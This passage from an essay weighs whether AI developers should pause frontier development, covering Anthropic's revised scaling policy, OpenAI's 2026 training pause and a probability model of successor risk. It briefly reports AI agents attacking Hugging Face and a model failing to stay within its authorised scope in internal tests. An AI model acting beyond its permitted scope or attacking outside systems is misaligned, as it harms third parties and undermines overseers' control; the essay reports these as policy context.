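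Karnofsky gives two further reasons, both about the company's own behaviour. The old policy implied that once Anthropic's models reached certain abilities, which its leaders thought might happen within two years, the company would need to protect them against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it to a similar degree. He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models were still below the thresholds, because finding that one had crossed them would have forced a damaging pause. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. But if he is right about the pressure, a rater who rewards strict pause commitments may also be rewarding an incentive to underestimate danger.

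GovAI's researchers compare three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and fallen behind when it paused. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have encouraged it to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why and published more about its risks, as it did. They prefer the last option, though their first reaction to the change was negative, and they note that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work.

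Critics answered Karnofsky in the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said the change broke a meaningful promise on which people had based career decisions. Critics also objected that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can rewrite the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replied that his own writing on such commitments had generally discussed exceptions, and that he had seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why any other company should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

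### The pauses of August and September 2026

Six months after Anthropic changed its policy, second-ranked OpenAI paused some of its training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and left a significant number of other jobs suspended until it could move them to more secure systems. It attributed these measures to its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July and to preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities in OpenAI's framework.

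OpenAI reported that the measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had stopped any development over safety, and notes that its framework committed it to a pause at the Critical threshold. OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had reached that threshold. This is some evidence of a company holding back despite the expense and delay, though reviewers had criticised its pause commitment a month earlier.

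Anthropic had taken the opposite position days earlier. It said a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios called this "a bit of a script flip" because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious company in public.

The contrast has at least two other explanations. OpenAI may have had more to fix. Its earlier monitoring had not covered every use of models with tools, and Anthropic argues that its own safeguards prevent the misbehaviour that would make a pause necessary. If so, OpenAI's pause is evidence of weaker precautions before August as well as of willingness to stop. The pause may also have helped OpenAI commercially. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios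 that without a pause the company would have lost even more of its researchers, though he thought it was making a legitimate effort.

Later disclosures make the contrast even less clear. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August), Anthropic said that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Anthropic could do this while still developing its main models, so the post need not contradict its earlier statement. In September, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably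 stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

All three companies therefore accepted some delay, though the evidence comes mostly from their own statements. These episodes cannot be used to rank the companies, because one with worse incidents has more occasions to pause and one with better safeguards may have fewer. They are also weak evidence of what a company would do if a long pause let a rival take the lead. Karnofsky had predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly because of a policy like Anthropic's, and a two-week pause does little to refute that. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, considered the pause a good sign because she thinks companies should take as long as they need to meet a reasonable safety standard. OpenAI says in *AI policy window*, from September, that its framework requires it to "slow or stop" work on systems it cannot safeguard,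 but it is rewriting that framework, so the requirement could change.

### Would a less careful company take its place?

Anthropic's case for continuing is one version of a common argument, that a careful company should not stop because a less careful one would take its place. Neither Anthropic nor Karnofsky cites safety ratings in making it. Still, the argument depends on some developers being more responsible than others, and the ratings are the most systematic public evidence of which ones are. Somebody who uses them to support the argument needs four premises:

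1. The ratings measure care.
2. The company that would take over is less careful than the one that stops.
3. The difference would last for as long as the successor held its place.
4. Keeping the more careful company at the frontier would reduce harm.

Safety ratings only partly measure care, because they depend heavily on what companies disclose. If care includes willingness to stop, a company that cites its carefulness as a reason not to pause has given up part of what made it more careful. Anthropic could answer that its protections against misuse remain in place, and that these matter more to public safety than a promise to pause that it might never have kept.

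Whether the gap is real and would last depends on the two companies. Large leads in the index have lasted better than small ones, but a successor could stay at the frontier for much longer than the index has existed.

The premise about harm is the most disputed. Karnofsky defends it by denying that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by racing although all would be better off if none did. He thinks some companies close to the frontier would see a competitor's pause as an opportunity. GovAI's researchers agree that the collective action problem is real, and Stein-Perlman also opposes pausing alone.

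FLI's panel rejects the argument because every company in the index except Mistral, which came last, could use it by pointing to a lower-rated rival. OpenAI could cite xAI, and xAI could cite DeepSeek. If each of them found this a good enough reason to continue, none would stop, and the careful ones would have given up the promise that set them apart. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts part of the case for continuing because he thinks the world needs powerful AI for defence. But in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he warns that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" and calls racing forward at all costs absurd.

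Critics also dispute the claim that a pause achieves nothing. GovAI's researchers say a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously and could have prompted governments or other companies to act. They think that publishing a report that calls the risk unacceptable while releasing the model anyway would not have the same effect.

Karnofsky's best reply is that a company may spend a long time unable to show either that its model is safe or that it is dangerous. Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its models helping people make weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argues that a company that paused in that position would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm. He concedes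 that pausing alone to "sound the alarm" might one day be the best option, but he doesn't want Anthropic to commit to it in advance. OpenAI was in a similar position when it paused in August, since it could not rule out a critical capability but had not confirmed one. Toner praised the pause, but it was too short to test how competitors or governments would respond to a long one.

A company that believes the argument should also want rules that bind its rivals, because such rules would remove its reason for continuing. GovAI's researchers think Anthropic has done less to get stronger regulation than its own logic implies it should, although they recognise that the political climate is difficult. Karnofsky has a financial interest in Anthropic, as a commenter pointed out. That is a reason to look for evidence from people who would not profit from his argument, though it doesn't make the argument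 wrong.

### Why the answer depends on the successor

Whether it is safer for a careful company to continue or stop depends partly on how its risk compares with its successor's. Let L be the chance of a catastrophe if the careful company stays at the frontier, S the chance if its successor takes over, and p the probability that the successor takes over when the careful company stops. If the danger disappears when nobody takes over, stopping carries a risk of p × S, so continuing is safer only if p is greater than L/S.

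Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the careful company continues (L), and that a successor is 80% likely to take its place if it stops (p). If the successor is almost as careful, with an 11% chance of catastrophe (S), stopping lowers the overall chance from 10% to 8.8%, so the company should stop. If the successor is much less careful and S is 30%, stopping raises the overall chance to 24%, so the company should continue. Continuing is safer only when the takeover is more than 91% likely with the first successor, or more than 33% likely with the second.

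The calculation leaves out the possibility that a pause might persuade others to slow down, which favours stopping, and that a company that continues might do safety research that makes its rivals' models safer, which favours continuing. It also leaves out that competitors are already at work, so when one company stops, the others may do only slightly more than they otherwise would. No one can convert index scores into probabilities of catastrophe, so the ratings can only suggest whether a given successor is more like the 11% case or the 30% case.

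OpenAI is close behind Anthropic in both the index and SaferAI's scores, and the August pauses give no clear reason to think it is the less careful of the two. On this evidence, Anthropic would do little for public safety by continuing just to keep OpenAI out of first place.

If xAI were the successor, the case would be much closer to the second. Anthropic's lead over xAI is large and has lasted through every edition, so the premises about the gap look reasonably well supported. The argument would still need evidence that xAI would gain ground if Anthropic stopped.

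If there were a 90% chance that the close rival took over and a 10% chance that the careless one did, the average S would be 12.9%. With p at 80%, stopping would then give a 10.3% chance of catastrophe, slightly worse than continuing. A modest chance of a very careless successor can therefore be enough to make continuing the safer choice, but slightly different guesses can reverse that result.

Karnofsky writes that "at least some companies" would treat a pause as an opportunity, but he declines to name them. Readers therefore cannot look up those companies' safety ratings to see whether the successor he fears would be far less careful than Anthropic or about as careful.
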